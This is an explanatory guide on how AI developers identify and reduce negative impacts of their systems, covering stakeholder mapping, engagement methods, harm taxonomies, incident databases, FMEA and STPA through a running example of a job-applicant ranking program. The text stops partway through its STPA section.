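# Negative impacts of AI systems: how developers identify them and reduce them

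## What is a negative impact of an AI system, and who can suffer one?

A negative impact of an AI system is any adverse effect on people, society or the environment. Some of these effects are accidental, some are certain once the system starts running, and some are what the buyer wanted the system to do. The people affected often never use the system. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites three men in the United States whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition software.

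Developers can find many such effects before release and reduce them, and governments, standards bodies and researchers have written much advice on how to do so. There is less evidence that the advice works. Kuehnert and colleagues collected 226 tools for responsible AI development and found signs of testing for only 82, including some whose creators had only worked through a hypothetical case.

Suppose an employer uses a program to rank 20,000 job applicants a year, of whom 4,000 are over 50. The program scores each application by comparing it with the records of people the employer has hired, and recruiters work down the list from the top. The software company that developed and supplies the program is the provider. The employer is the deployer because it uses the program in its own work. The recruiters are users. The applicants are affected non-users because the program affects them but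 they do not operate it.

All of these are stakeholders, meaning people or organisations that can affect a system, can be affected by it, or believe they are. Stakeholders also include people whose old applications went into the program's training data, and a trade union that speaks for older workers. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for large language models (the systems behind chatbots), lists exploitative data-labelling work and environmental damage among the harms that arise before anyone uses a model.

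### From hazard to harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards federations, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition suits a power tool, but a program that ranks job applicants rarely injures anyone. An applicant may instead be denied a job or the equal treatment required by law. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, adds violations of human rights, breaches of labour and intellectual property law, disruption of critical infrastructure and harm to communities. It also counts psychological harm as harm to health. For AI, then, harm is damage to a person's health, rights, livelihood, dignity or property, or to a group, society or the environment.

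A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Suppose the ranking program has learned from past hiring decisions to give low scores to people who graduated long ago. That is a hazard, but it harms nobody while the program is only on a test machine. Harm follows only if people are exposed to the hazard (older applicants apply) and an event then affects them (the program ranks a well-qualified 54-year-old below the point where the recruiters stop reading). The harm is that she loses a job she would otherwise have got. The OECD defines "hazard" a little differently, as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, so a near miss counts as one. It also looks beyond the AI model for hazards in the system's design, training and operating context.

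Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC split the likelihood into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the example, these are how many older people apply, how often the program wrongly ranks one of them too low, and whether anyone checks the ranking before the rejection goes out. An average across all applicants can hide a higher rate of harm in one group. If the program wrongly ranks 200 applicants too low each year, that is 1% of everyone who applies, but if all 200 are over 50, it is 5% of the older applicants and none of the others.

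A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely, less severe or easier to repair, and it can act at any link in the chain. The provider could remove graduation dates from the data. The employer could have a recruiter review some low-ranked applications, or let applicants appeal. The risk that remains after mitigation is called the residual risk, and there is nearly always some. Even without graduation dates, for example, the program can still estimate age from the length of a career.

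### Accidental, certain and intended effects

The chain from hazard to harm fits accidents best. When a hiring program rejects a good candidate, nobody, including the employer, wanted that outcome, so it makes sense to ask how often it happens and how to make it rarer.

Other effects are certain. The program processes the personal data of all 20,000 applicants, so the remaining questions are how much the processing intrudes on them and whether its purpose justifies it. The answers depend on what the program reads (only CVs, or also social media posts) and on how long the employer keeps the results.

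Some negative impacts are intended. An employer may buy an AI system in order to employ fewer recruiters. The employer saves on wages, but the recruiters lose their jobs, and debugging can't prevent this because the system is working as intended. A team that searches only for malfunctions will therefore miss a large part of what its system does. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is broader, covering harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. Harm can also occur before release, as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected material.

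Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the developer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a provider might sell the ranking as an aid to judgement, while busy recruiters treat it as the decision and never look at the lower half of the list. ISO/IEC tell designers to plan for such behaviour, even where the supplier considers it the user's fault.

### Where the demand to minimise negative impacts comes from

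In Europe, an influential version of the demand came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Under accountability, the group asked developers whether they had carried out a risk or impact assessment that took account of stakeholders "(in)directly affected" by the system. The bracketed "in" extends the question beyond the rejected applicant to the applicant's family and the recruiter who loses a job.

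The group tested the questions in the second half of 2019, including through fifty in-depth interviews with selected organisations, and published a revised version in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It is a questionnaire that an organisation answers about its own system. The group wants a team to assess effects on fundamental rights first. For the ranking program, the team would ask whether the program could discriminate on any of a long list of grounds, including age, and whether they have ways to test for discrimination and correct it during development, deployment and use.

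The duty to minimise negative impacts stands, as before, under accountability. The group changed the subheading from "minimising and reporting negative impact" to "Risk Management", and the questions there mostly concern arrangements inside the organisation. A team has to say whether it has:

- planned outside guidance or third-party audits, and whether these continue after development ends;
- organised risk training, and considered setting up an ethics review board;
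- set up a process to monitor the system against the whole list, and to document trade-offs where two requirements conflict;
- given suppliers, users, workers and the people the system affects a way to report risks or biases;
- built in means of redress, if the system can adversely affect individuals.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's glossary defines redress to include procedures, planned from the design phase, for detecting and correcting wrong decisions made by "a perfectly functioning system", so the term covers more than fixing bugs.

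The questions about which people a system could affect are under other headings. Under fairness, the team has to say whether it has identified people the system could affect indirectly, and whether some groups might bear a disproportionate share of the effects. The questions under societal well-being cover effects beyond users and subjects (the group's word for the people a system affects), and whether the organisation informed and consulted workers and their unions in advance. A provider that read only the accountability pages could set up an ethics board and a complaints address without asking how its system affects applicants over 50.

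The list is also easy to satisfy, because many of its questions begin "Did you consider" and a team can honestly answer yes after a short conversation. The group suggests that a multidisciplinary team answer the questions, possibly with outsiders, but its examples of members are designers, developers, data scientists, procurement and legal officers, front-end staff and management, none of whom represents the people the system ranks. The group also does not guarantee that completing the list means a system meets the seven requirements.

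Similar demands have since appeared outside the European Union. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) opens with scoping questions about proportionality and who should take part in governing a project. A voluntary international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on assessing effects on individuals and societies, rather than the risks to a project or company that software managers traditionally track. It covers benefits and harms, and intended and unintended uses.

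### The stages of development, and the case for acting early

Kuehnert and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into nine stages, which can be merged into six without losing much. Decisions made at each stage can introduce harms.

| Stage | What the team does | How a harm could enter the ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides what problem to solve, whether AI improves on current practice, and how to state the problem as a technical task | The team defines a good applicant as one who resembles past hires |
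| Data | Collects, labels and cleans records | The records contain few successful applicants over 50 |
| Training | Chooses a type of model and fits it to the data | The model picks up graduation year as a signal |
| Testing | Checks that the system works and meets set thresholds, including for fairness | The team measures accuracy for all applicants together and never for those over 50 |
| Release | Fits the system into a larger decision process | Recruiters read only the top of the list |
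| Operation | Records the system's behaviour and responds to problems | Nobody follows up the people the program ranked low, so its mistakes stay invisible |

The rows depend on one another because, according to *LAAF*, a harm that a team doesn't address at one stage reappears at the next. In the table's first row, for example, a definition of merit based on past hires determines which records the team collects, what the model learns from them and which answers count as correct in testing.

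A harm is usually cheaper to remove early, but the most familiar argument for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. Software engineers have long held that a defect costs much more to fix the longer it stays in a product. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to advanced AI, repeats the strong form of this claim, that costs rise exponentially. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation of the claim to one 1981 book and its related works, and tested it on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found no consistent or large increase. The steepest rise in median fix time, and the only statistically distinct one, was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 minutes in unit testing. The median for coding mistakes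 rose from 10 minutes to 16.

This doesn't settle the question for AI. The projects were mostly small, with a median length of 61 days and a median team of six, and all followed a development method promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. More importantly, the measurements stop at acceptance testing, so they leave out repairs after release, where the largest cost ratios have been reported. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM have reported that a fix after delivery on large projects costs 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as an early one, but the raw data behind those ratios are not available to check.

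One better reason to start early is that some choices are hard to undo once others depend on them. *AI LEGO* (2025), a paper on cooperation between different specialists in AI companies, says that by the time many tools reveal a problem, choices such as data sources, task definitions and proxies (measurable stand-ins for what the team wants to know) are already hard to change. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) adds that some ethical problems are inherent in how a team has framed its task and need a fundamental redesign. If "resembles past hires" is the wrong definition of a good applicant, the provider needs a new definition, probably new data, and another round of training and testing.

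The other reason is that after release, faults harm people outside the team. A fault that takes three months to discover will have affected the ranking of about 5,000 applicants, and correcting the program will not give any of them back a job they missed. Early changes also tend to last. ISO/IEC put changes to the design ahead of added safeguards and instructions because safeguards can fail and users might not follow instructions. Still, a team cannot find everything at the start, and it could not learn from a statement of purpose that recruiters stop reading after the first page.

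The available tools don't fit this reasoning well. Kuehnert and colleagues found that, of the tools with some evidence of testing, 59.8% address choosing and fitting a model, while only 17.1% address the first stage, when a team can still decide not to build the system. 9.8% serve the communities a system affects. Only one tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, serves those communities at the first stage, when they could still say whether they want the system at all.

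## How do developers work out who will be affected?

A team cannot ask people about a system's effects until it knows who those people are. The usual way to find out is to follow the system from its data to its consequences and list everyone along the route. For the program that ranks job applicants, a first list might read:

- people whose data the provider uses: past applicants and employees whose records train the program, most of whom have never heard of it
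- people who build it: the provider's engineers, and contractors who label the records
- people who operate it: recruiters, their managers and whoever answers complaints
- people it ranks: 20,000 applicants a year
- people who bear knock-on effects: applicants' families, recruiters whose jobs disappear, and charities that help people who keep getting rejected
- people who can change it from outside: a trade union, an equality regulator, legislators

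The provider can fill in the first three lines from contracts and data records. Filling in the rest requires knowledge of the job market, which engineers may not have. The same person can appear twice. For example, a recruiter might use the program today and lose their job to it next year. Software can now draft lists like this one, but someone still has to check them.

Value sensitive design, a method that brings human values into the early stages of design, divides the people a system may affect into direct and indirect stakeholders. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) describes direct stakeholders as people who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as people the system affects. For a system that ranks job applicants, recruiters are direct stakeholders and an applicant's family are indirect ones. Applicants are harder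 to classify, because they fill in a form but never see the ranking.

"People the system affects" can include almost anyone. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the same problem for any system open to the public. Researchers in value sensitive design therefore added a third category, key stakeholders, for people the technology affects significantly, and left designers to decide who they are.

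Ajmani and colleagues tested the definition on an imaginary program that predicts for judges whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a private prison would earn more if the program overestimated the risk, so he is affected and his views count under the definition. A legislator who will never use the program or feel its effects doesn't count, even though she may have to decide whether courts can use it. In hiring, a firm that sells CV coaching would be a stakeholder because it profits when applicants can't tell what the program selects for, while a legislator who votes on hiring law might not be one. If a team also counts people who can affect the system, as stakeholder theory in business studies has long done, it would include the legislator, and its list would be even longer.

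Ajmani and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to count only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation, which excludes the prison owner but might exclude too many others. A rejected applicant, for example, has no contract with the provider, and the two sides often dispute whether the provider owes her anything. The argument for including the legislator is also incomplete, because it infers an obligation from her election without explaining what the system owes her. The other remedy keeps the wide definition and gives priority to people from marginalised communities. That seems more workable, because a long list takes little effort to make, while a team has limited attention to give the people on it.

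### Splitting groups whose members would fare differently

A group like "applicants" is too broad to be useful. In its workbook *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tells project teams to consider the nine characteristics protected by Britain's Equality Act 2010 when they identify stakeholders. These include age, sex, race, disability and religion. It also tells teams to consider "vulnerability factors", meaning any other circumstances that could expose people to harm from the project.

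Developers have two reasons to split a group. First, the program may treat its members differently. For example, someone who took five years off to raise children looks less like past hires than someone of the same age who never stopped working. Second, the same rejection may harm some members more than others. In a town with one large employer, a rejected applicant may have nowhere else to apply.

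The 5% error rate for applicants over 50 in the earlier example means 200 mistakes among 4,000 people. If 400 of them have long career breaks and account for 100 of the mistakes, the error rate is 25% for that group and under 3% for the other 3,600. A team that stopped after splitting applicants by age would see only the 5% rate. But splitting can't go on indefinitely, because a group of nine people is too small to give a reliable error rate. It is sensible to stop when another split wouldn't change what the team does.

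### The Turing Institute's engagement process

Researchers at the Institute wrote *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) as a proposal for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. It sets out five activities for a team that has such a list: analysing the stakeholders, reflecting on the team's own position, setting an objective, choosing a method, and going back over the results with the stakeholders. The team does the first four internally, using project documents and desk research.

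In the analysis, the team asks which groups the system is most likely to affect, which have the greatest needs, and which have the most and least power. The team does this to find the people who are most exposed and have the least influence, and to make a special effort to reach them.

Team members then write down their own position in society, including their age, education, social background and place in the company. Social scientists call this positionality. Writing it down helps the team see whose views it is missing. For example, if everyone on the provider's team is under 40 and found their job through a friend, nobody on the team has sent out sixty applications at 55 and heard nothing back.

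The objective settles how much say people will have. Leslie and colleagues give four levels:

- Inform: the team tells people what it has decided.
- Consult: people give their views on topics the team has chosen.
- Partner: people share in choosing the topics and making the decisions.
- Empower: people have a high degree of control over the agenda and the decisions.

The level of engagement should rise with the risk, and a method from a lower level cannot replace one from a higher level. For example, a provider that promises older applicants a partnership does not keep that promise by sending them a newsletter.

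The team chooses a method based on money, time and what participants need, such as transport, childcare or payment. Finally, it shows its list of affected people to those on it and asks who is missing. They may name many people the team would not have thought of.

This process is somewhat circular, because the team's own early estimate of the risk determines how much it involves other people. A team that overlooks age discrimination may rate its program as low-risk and then skip the conversations that would have revealed the mistake. Leslie and colleagues partly guard against this by recommending that even a team that has found no adverse effects should at least consult civil society organisations and people whose rights the system could affect. They also warn that engagement can become a way of making a project look legitimate. Their main safeguard is to make the team write down in advance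 what it wants from participants and how they can influence the outcome, though this helps only if somebody later holds the team to it.

### Ranking stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency

No team can talk to everyone, so it has to choose, and a widely used tool for this comes from business studies. In a 1997 paper, Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed that managers prioritize stakeholders by three attributes: power (the ability to impose one's will), legitimacy (a claim that fits social norms or the law) and urgency (how critical and time-sensitive the claim is). Stakeholders with all three get the most attention, and those with only one get the least. The paper compares those with only urgency to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears".

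Here is how the model might sort some of the people around the ranking program:

| Stakeholder | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Yes: it pays for the program | Yes: it has a contract | Yes: it starts hiring in spring | 3 |
| Trade union with no current dispute | Yes: it can start one | Yes: it speaks for its members | No | 2 |
| Applicant over 50 who has complained | No | Yes: the law protects her from age discrimination | Yes | 2 |
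| Applicant over 50 who doesn't know that a program ranked her | No | Yes: the same law protects her | No: she is not pressing a claim | 1 |

The person least able to protect herself comes last. Her priority depends largely on how the team interprets "urgency". If it means that a serious harm is close, the applicant who knows nothing about the program also has an urgent claim. But a busy team is more likely to notice people who complain than people who don't.

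This outcome is less surprising because Mitchell, Agle and Wood designed the model to explain whom managers do notice. They treated who should count as a stakeholder as a separate question. A team that uses the model to choose its interviewees treats a description of whom managers notice as a rule for whom to consult.

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) adds harm as a fourth criterion. If developers simply counted criteria, the unaware applicant would still rank below the employer, because she would meet two and the employer three. She would be protected only if harm alone were enough to put a person on the list. The Turing Institute's workbook comes closer to this, since a group can qualify through its vulnerability alone.

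By contrast, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which analyses the chains of organisations that supply AI systems, concentrates on urgency and power, on the grounds that these supply chains are too new for anyone to have settled what makes a claim legitimate. This may suit a study of how companies depend on one another, but for the ranking program it would leave out legitimacy, the only attribute that the unaware applicant has.

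Recording how much power each group has is still useful, because it shows who could change the program and who will need help to be heard. Leslie and colleagues ask who has the most and the least power, then direct the extra effort towards those with the least. A ranking of whom to invite doesn't show how to weigh one group's harm against another's benefit.

### Whom companies consult in practice

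Most official guidance recommends that developers involve the people their systems affect, while most developers involve their customers. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared guidance with practice. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to share decision-making power, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks.

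Practitioners answered most of the survey questions about one system they had worked on. While 32% said the system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people in development. Similarly, 28% said it affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. By contrast, 58% had involved typical users.

The comparison of 32% with 11% makes the industry look slightly better than it is, because some of the practitioners who involved non-users did not expect to affect them. Among those who did expect to affect non-users, 14% involved them (about 6 of 42). Among those who expected to affect the general public, 8% involved it (about 3 of 37). Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it, but with numbers this small, the survey could easily have missed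 a modest difference.

Practitioners involved people mainly for commercial reasons. The most common reason was to understand people's needs (58%), and only 11% did so to give affected people a say. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had found significant risks to a vulnerable group and said managers would act only "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers". Seven said the findings could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

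Developers also tended to involve people late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which can only happen once there is something to try out. None of the interviewees had worked with users or affected non-users to define a system's objective. For example, an older applicant who joins at the prototype stage can comment on the application form, but by then the provider has already decided to rank people by their resemblance to past hires.

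Legal duties might change developers' incentives to involve people who are affected by a system but don't use it. In regulated industries, 17% of practitioners had involved such people, compared with 5% elsewhere. The gap is suggestive but not statistically significant after correcting for the study's fifteen comparisons.

The sample was also narrow. Of the practitioners, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less. Ninety-nine of the 130 came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions and people's own accounts of their jobs. They also advertised the survey as being about stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who care about it. If so, the true figures are probably lower. But the survey may also have missed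 some involvement, because an engineer doesn't always know whom a colleague in user research has interviewed.

### Ways of hearing affected people

Leslie and colleagues compare the methods a team can choose from. The main trade-off is between hearing a few people at length and hearing many people briefly.

| Method | What it is good for | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | People can voice their concerns more openly | They take time, can feel intrusive, and depend on the questions the team thought of |
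| Focus group | It can produce ideas the team did not expect | Powerful participants can steer it, and others may go along with them |
| Citizens' jury: 12 to 24 people who deliberate for two to seven days | It examines one clear question in depth | It needs an independent facilitator, and a small group may not reflect wider opinion |
| Citizens' panel: dozens or even thousands of people | It can represent a whole town or region | It is expensive to set up, and the organisers must keep renewing the membership |
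| Online survey | It is cheap and reaches many people | It misses people without internet access, and the team chooses the questions |

Surveys can also ask open-ended questions. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 people in the United States to think up uses for AI and pick the one they thought AI would change most. The participants described its benefits, the harm if the AI failed and if somebody misused it, and the groups that would suffer most. They then described who would gain and who would lose if nobody ever built it. Finally, they said whether developers should go ahead.

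The participants raised harms, such as distrust of institutions, that complement the lists experts have drawn up. Their final verdicts depended more on what they thought would happen if nobody built the system than on what would happen if somebody did, so providers have good reason to ask about both. For example, an applicant might accept a computer ranking if the alternative is a recruiter who reads the first 300 applications and discards the rest.

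The survey was cheap, at about $1,200 before the website's fees and the researchers' time. The median participant took 25.2 minutes and earned $9.67 an hour, or about $4 in total. The researchers recruited evenly across ten combinations of ethnicity and age so that a large majority would not dominate the results. But participants judged uses they had thought up themselves, so a company can learn little from their answers about a particular product. A provider could ask job seekers over 50 the same questions about its ranking program, though Mun and colleagues did not test that version.

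Mapping workshops are more specialised. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops about Avola, a program that applies legal rules to help caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who can receive welfare benefits. The researchers drew a map of the people, organisations and procedures around Avola, based mostly on the city's public register of the algorithms it uses, and printed it on large sheets of paper. In two three-hour workshops, six people marked what was missing from the map. Two came from the city, two from civil society organisations and two from the office of the ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city.

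Each group saw different gaps. The civil society staff added other places where people could complain, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts, and asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments. The city's staff filled in the chain of politicians who approve the system. The ombudsman's staff added support organisations for young people and asked whether residents know which data the city uses about them.

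The researchers then used the combined map in an STPA, a safety analysis that works backward from losses to the control failures that could cause them. They found hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone. For example, if the city handles complaints one at a time without looking for patterns, the developer might not hear about a systematic error, and the city would keep wrongly refusing benefits.

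The ombudsman's staff had doubts about the method, and one pointed out that the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. No benefit claimants took part. de Troya and colleagues explain that people can recognise an injustice without technical or legal knowledge, but often need such knowledge to make their case, and that intermediaries can supply it. This is a good reason to invite intermediaries, but a weaker reason to leave out claimants, who know best what it is like to deal with the system. For the ranking program, a union or an employment charity could be the intermediary. However, a private employer's software would not normally appear in a city's register, so the provider would have to supply the information for the map.

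One objection to all of these methods is that consulting people changes little if they have no power. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about software projects that involved outside stakeholders. Most of the projects gave those people no influence over core objectives. Nearly half of the people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said the hard part was getting the company to act on what it had heard.

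People can provide valuable information even when they have no vote. The civil society staff in the Dutch workshops had no formal authority over the city, but their questions helped expose hazards. Someone with authority then has to fix those hazards.

The objection seems stronger for some decisions than for others. Older applicants might mention that the form requires a graduation year, and the provider can easily remove that question. Applicants would find it much harder to influence whether the system ranks people by their resemblance to past hires, because changing that threatens the product, and a company can easily ignore advice it doesn't have to follow. At the very least, a team can tell people which decisions are still open before they agree to help.

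### People who are on nobody's list

If developers consider only the people a product will affect once it goes on sale, they leave out anyone it affects during development. For example, if a test version of the ranking program has access to a live email account, it could send rejections to real people months before launch. The team would think of those people only if someone asked what the program can access during testing.

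A system can also harm people as a group while helping each of them individually. Suppose an AI assistant sends out 200 job applications a week for each user. Each job seeker has a reason to use it, because more applications mean more chances of getting a job. If everyone uses it, employers receive far more applications, recruiters read a smaller share of them, and careful applicants may have to send out as many to keep up. Interviews with satisfied users would not reveal this. A team can check for such effects with little effort by asking, for each group on its list, what would happen if every member used the system at once.

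## How can a team find harms before a system is in use?

Once a team knows whom its system could affect, it can consult lists of harms that similar systems have caused, hold a workshop to imagine the consequences of its own, run a hazard analysis to find ways the design could go wrong, and test a prototype. The team can use lists and workshops as soon as it has an idea for the system. A hazard analysis also requires a rough plan of who will do what, and testing requires a working prototype. Each method misses harms that another would catch.

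### Lists of harms and records of incidents

The cheapest place to start is a list that somebody else has made. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five types. For the program that ranks job applicants, examples might be:

- representational harm, which reinforces a demeaning or stereotyped view of a group: the program labels older applicants "low potential"
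- allocative harm, which denies people opportunities or resources: it ranks a qualified applicant too low
- quality-of-service harm, where a system works worse for some groups: it misreads CVs from people who trained abroad, and they have to type everything in again
- interpersonal harm, which damages relations between people: a recruiter uses the applicant database to find a former partner's address
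- social system harm, which makes society less equal or less stable: many employers buy the same program, so the same people fail everywhere they apply

An engineer who thinks of bias as a wrong score would probably find the allocative harm and might miss the other four. But a list can also narrow a team's thinking, and Shelby and colleagues warn that theirs could "hinder practitioners' imagination". They drew mainly on academic work with a Eurocentric outlook, so they left out much of what community campaigners have written.

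Longer lists exist, including the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collect from other people's lists. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the database began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks and had passed 1,700 by its fourth version in December 2025, after the researchers had added 31 more frameworks. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that even the most thorough of the original frameworks missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them, which is a good reason to consult more than one list. No team can discuss 1,700 entries, so in practice it would pick from the repository's seven domains and 24 subdomains.

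Besides these lists of possible harms, a team can consult incident databases, which record harms that people have reported. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public and from experts, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both consist mainly of news articles grouped by event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such records are mostly too general to explain causes. For example, analysts attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", which doesn't show a developer what to change.

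Most harms never reach an incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and get the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. The case of the well-qualified 54-year-old whom the ranking program placed too low would usually fail at the first filter, because her rejection email looks like any other. If half of all cases got through each filter (an invented figure), 200 wrongly ranked applicants would produce about three entries.

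The cases that do reach incident databases are unrepresentative. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims and to miss slow or diffuse ones, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. A company's fame also affects which incidents are recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent.

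Records of past incidents can miss some harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that all of them were reported by third parties, such as journalists or regulators, and none included a child's own account. Growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of recorded incidents in 13 categories of harm, but it also leaves out effects that build up over many events, such as job losses.

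Even the number of entries is hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries covered broad statements about many users. So although an entry is good evidence that a kind of harm is possible, finding none is weak evidence that a system is safe, especially if it is hiring software from a small provider that journalists haven't heard of.

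### Imagining the consequences

A new product may cause harms that no list contains, and teams can look for them with structured foresight. One common exercise is the Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn devised in 1971. A group writes a change, such as "the employer ranks applicants with a program", in the middle of a sheet of paper. They write its direct consequences in a ring around it, the consequences of those in a second ring, and the consequences of those in a third. They draw lines to connect each consequence to its cause.

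In one possible chain of effects from the ranking program, recruiters read only the top of the list, so applicants learn to copy phrases from the job advertisement. CVs then start to look alike, and the employer adds a three-hour unpaid test to tell applicants apart. An applicant with two children and a full-time job may not have three hours. In another possible chain, the employer cuts its recruiting staff. Soon the remaining recruiters have no time to check the ranking, and after a few years they no longer remember how to judge an unusual CV without it.

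The wheel is good at finding indirect effects on people who never use the system, but bad at showing which of those effects matter. If each link in a chain of three has a 50% chance of happening, the whole chain has a 12.5% chance, yet effects in the outer ring look as likely as those in the inner one. The wheel also quickly becomes crowded. Five consequences for every item would give 5 in the first ring, 25 in the second and 125 in the third, so a group has to drop most branches and will tend to keep those it already believes in.

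Empathy mapping examines a system from one person's point of view. The team puts a stakeholder in the middle of a page and fills in what she sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels when dealing with the system, often adding what she fears and hopes to gain. For example, a 54-year-old job applicant sees a form that won't accept her application without a graduation year, hears from friends that software screens out older people, and deletes the first ten years of her career from her CV. The deletion matters to the provider because it means older applicants may be hiding experience that would help them.

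However, unless someone has talked to applicants, an empathy map records what the team believes about them. The team could fill in every box without noticing that it was guessing. The map works best for organising interviews, or for preparing for them by showing which boxes nobody can fill without guessing.

Workshops often combine several exercises. CASMI's *AI Safety*, a report from a research centre at Northwestern University, describes a workshop for people working in medicine, journalism and law. Participants first worked alone, listing as many benefits and harms of AI as they could. They then grouped similar ideas, arranged them by impact and rewrote the most important as questions beginning "How might we". Finally, they wrote short stories with specific settings, characters and events. One medical story was about a recommendation system that skews professional advancement.

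CASMI counts the event as a validation of the story-writing exercise. The event suggests that professionals from outside computing can produce detailed scenarios quickly, but to learn whether the exercise predicts harm, someone would have to compare the stories with what actually happened years later.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Safety engineers work from the design of a particular system. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, an analyst lists each component of a system or step of a process and asks how it could fail. For each failure, the analyst writes down the effect, the cause and how anyone would notice, then scores from 1 to 10 how severe the effect is, how often the failure is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect. The analyst multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and the team deals first with the failures that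 have the highest numbers.

The ranking program reads an applicant's work history as one of its steps, and it could fail there by treating a five-year career break as missing data. An analyst might score this failure 7 for severity, 6 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get 336 out of a possible 1,000. If the upload page went offline for an hour, the scores might be 3, 4 and 1, for a product of 12.

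Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is easy to learn and works well when harm comes from a broken part. It is weaker when every part does its job but the parts interact badly. For example, a model can rank applicants exactly as its developers intended, and recruiters can follow their instructions, but a good applicant can still lose out because of how the rankings and instructions interact. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), FMEA improves reliability by finding failures, while analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe states of the whole system, without estimating how likely they are.

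### An STPA of the ranking program

STPA has four steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent, maps who controls what, finds the control actions that could be unsafe, and works out why someone might take them.

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the ranking program there could be three:

- L1: a qualified applicant loses a job for a reason that has nothing to do with the work
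- L2: the employer misses good candidates
- L3: the provider loses customers or a lawsuit

This short list shapes the rest of the analysis. If only the provider's managers wrote it, it might contain only L3. de Troya and colleagues note that analysts normally consult designers, managers, engineers, policymakers and operators, who all know the system from the inside. Applicants would be more likely to suggest L1.

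Next the analyst names the hazards. One (H1) is that a qualified applicant sits below the point where recruiters stop reading, which could cause L1 and L2. Another (H2) is that nobody who could correct the program knows about its mistakes, which could cause all three. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as "qualified applicants must not sit below the point where recruiters stop reading", though nothing enforces the constraint yet.

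The second step is to map the control structure. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. It acts on something and receives feedback about the result.

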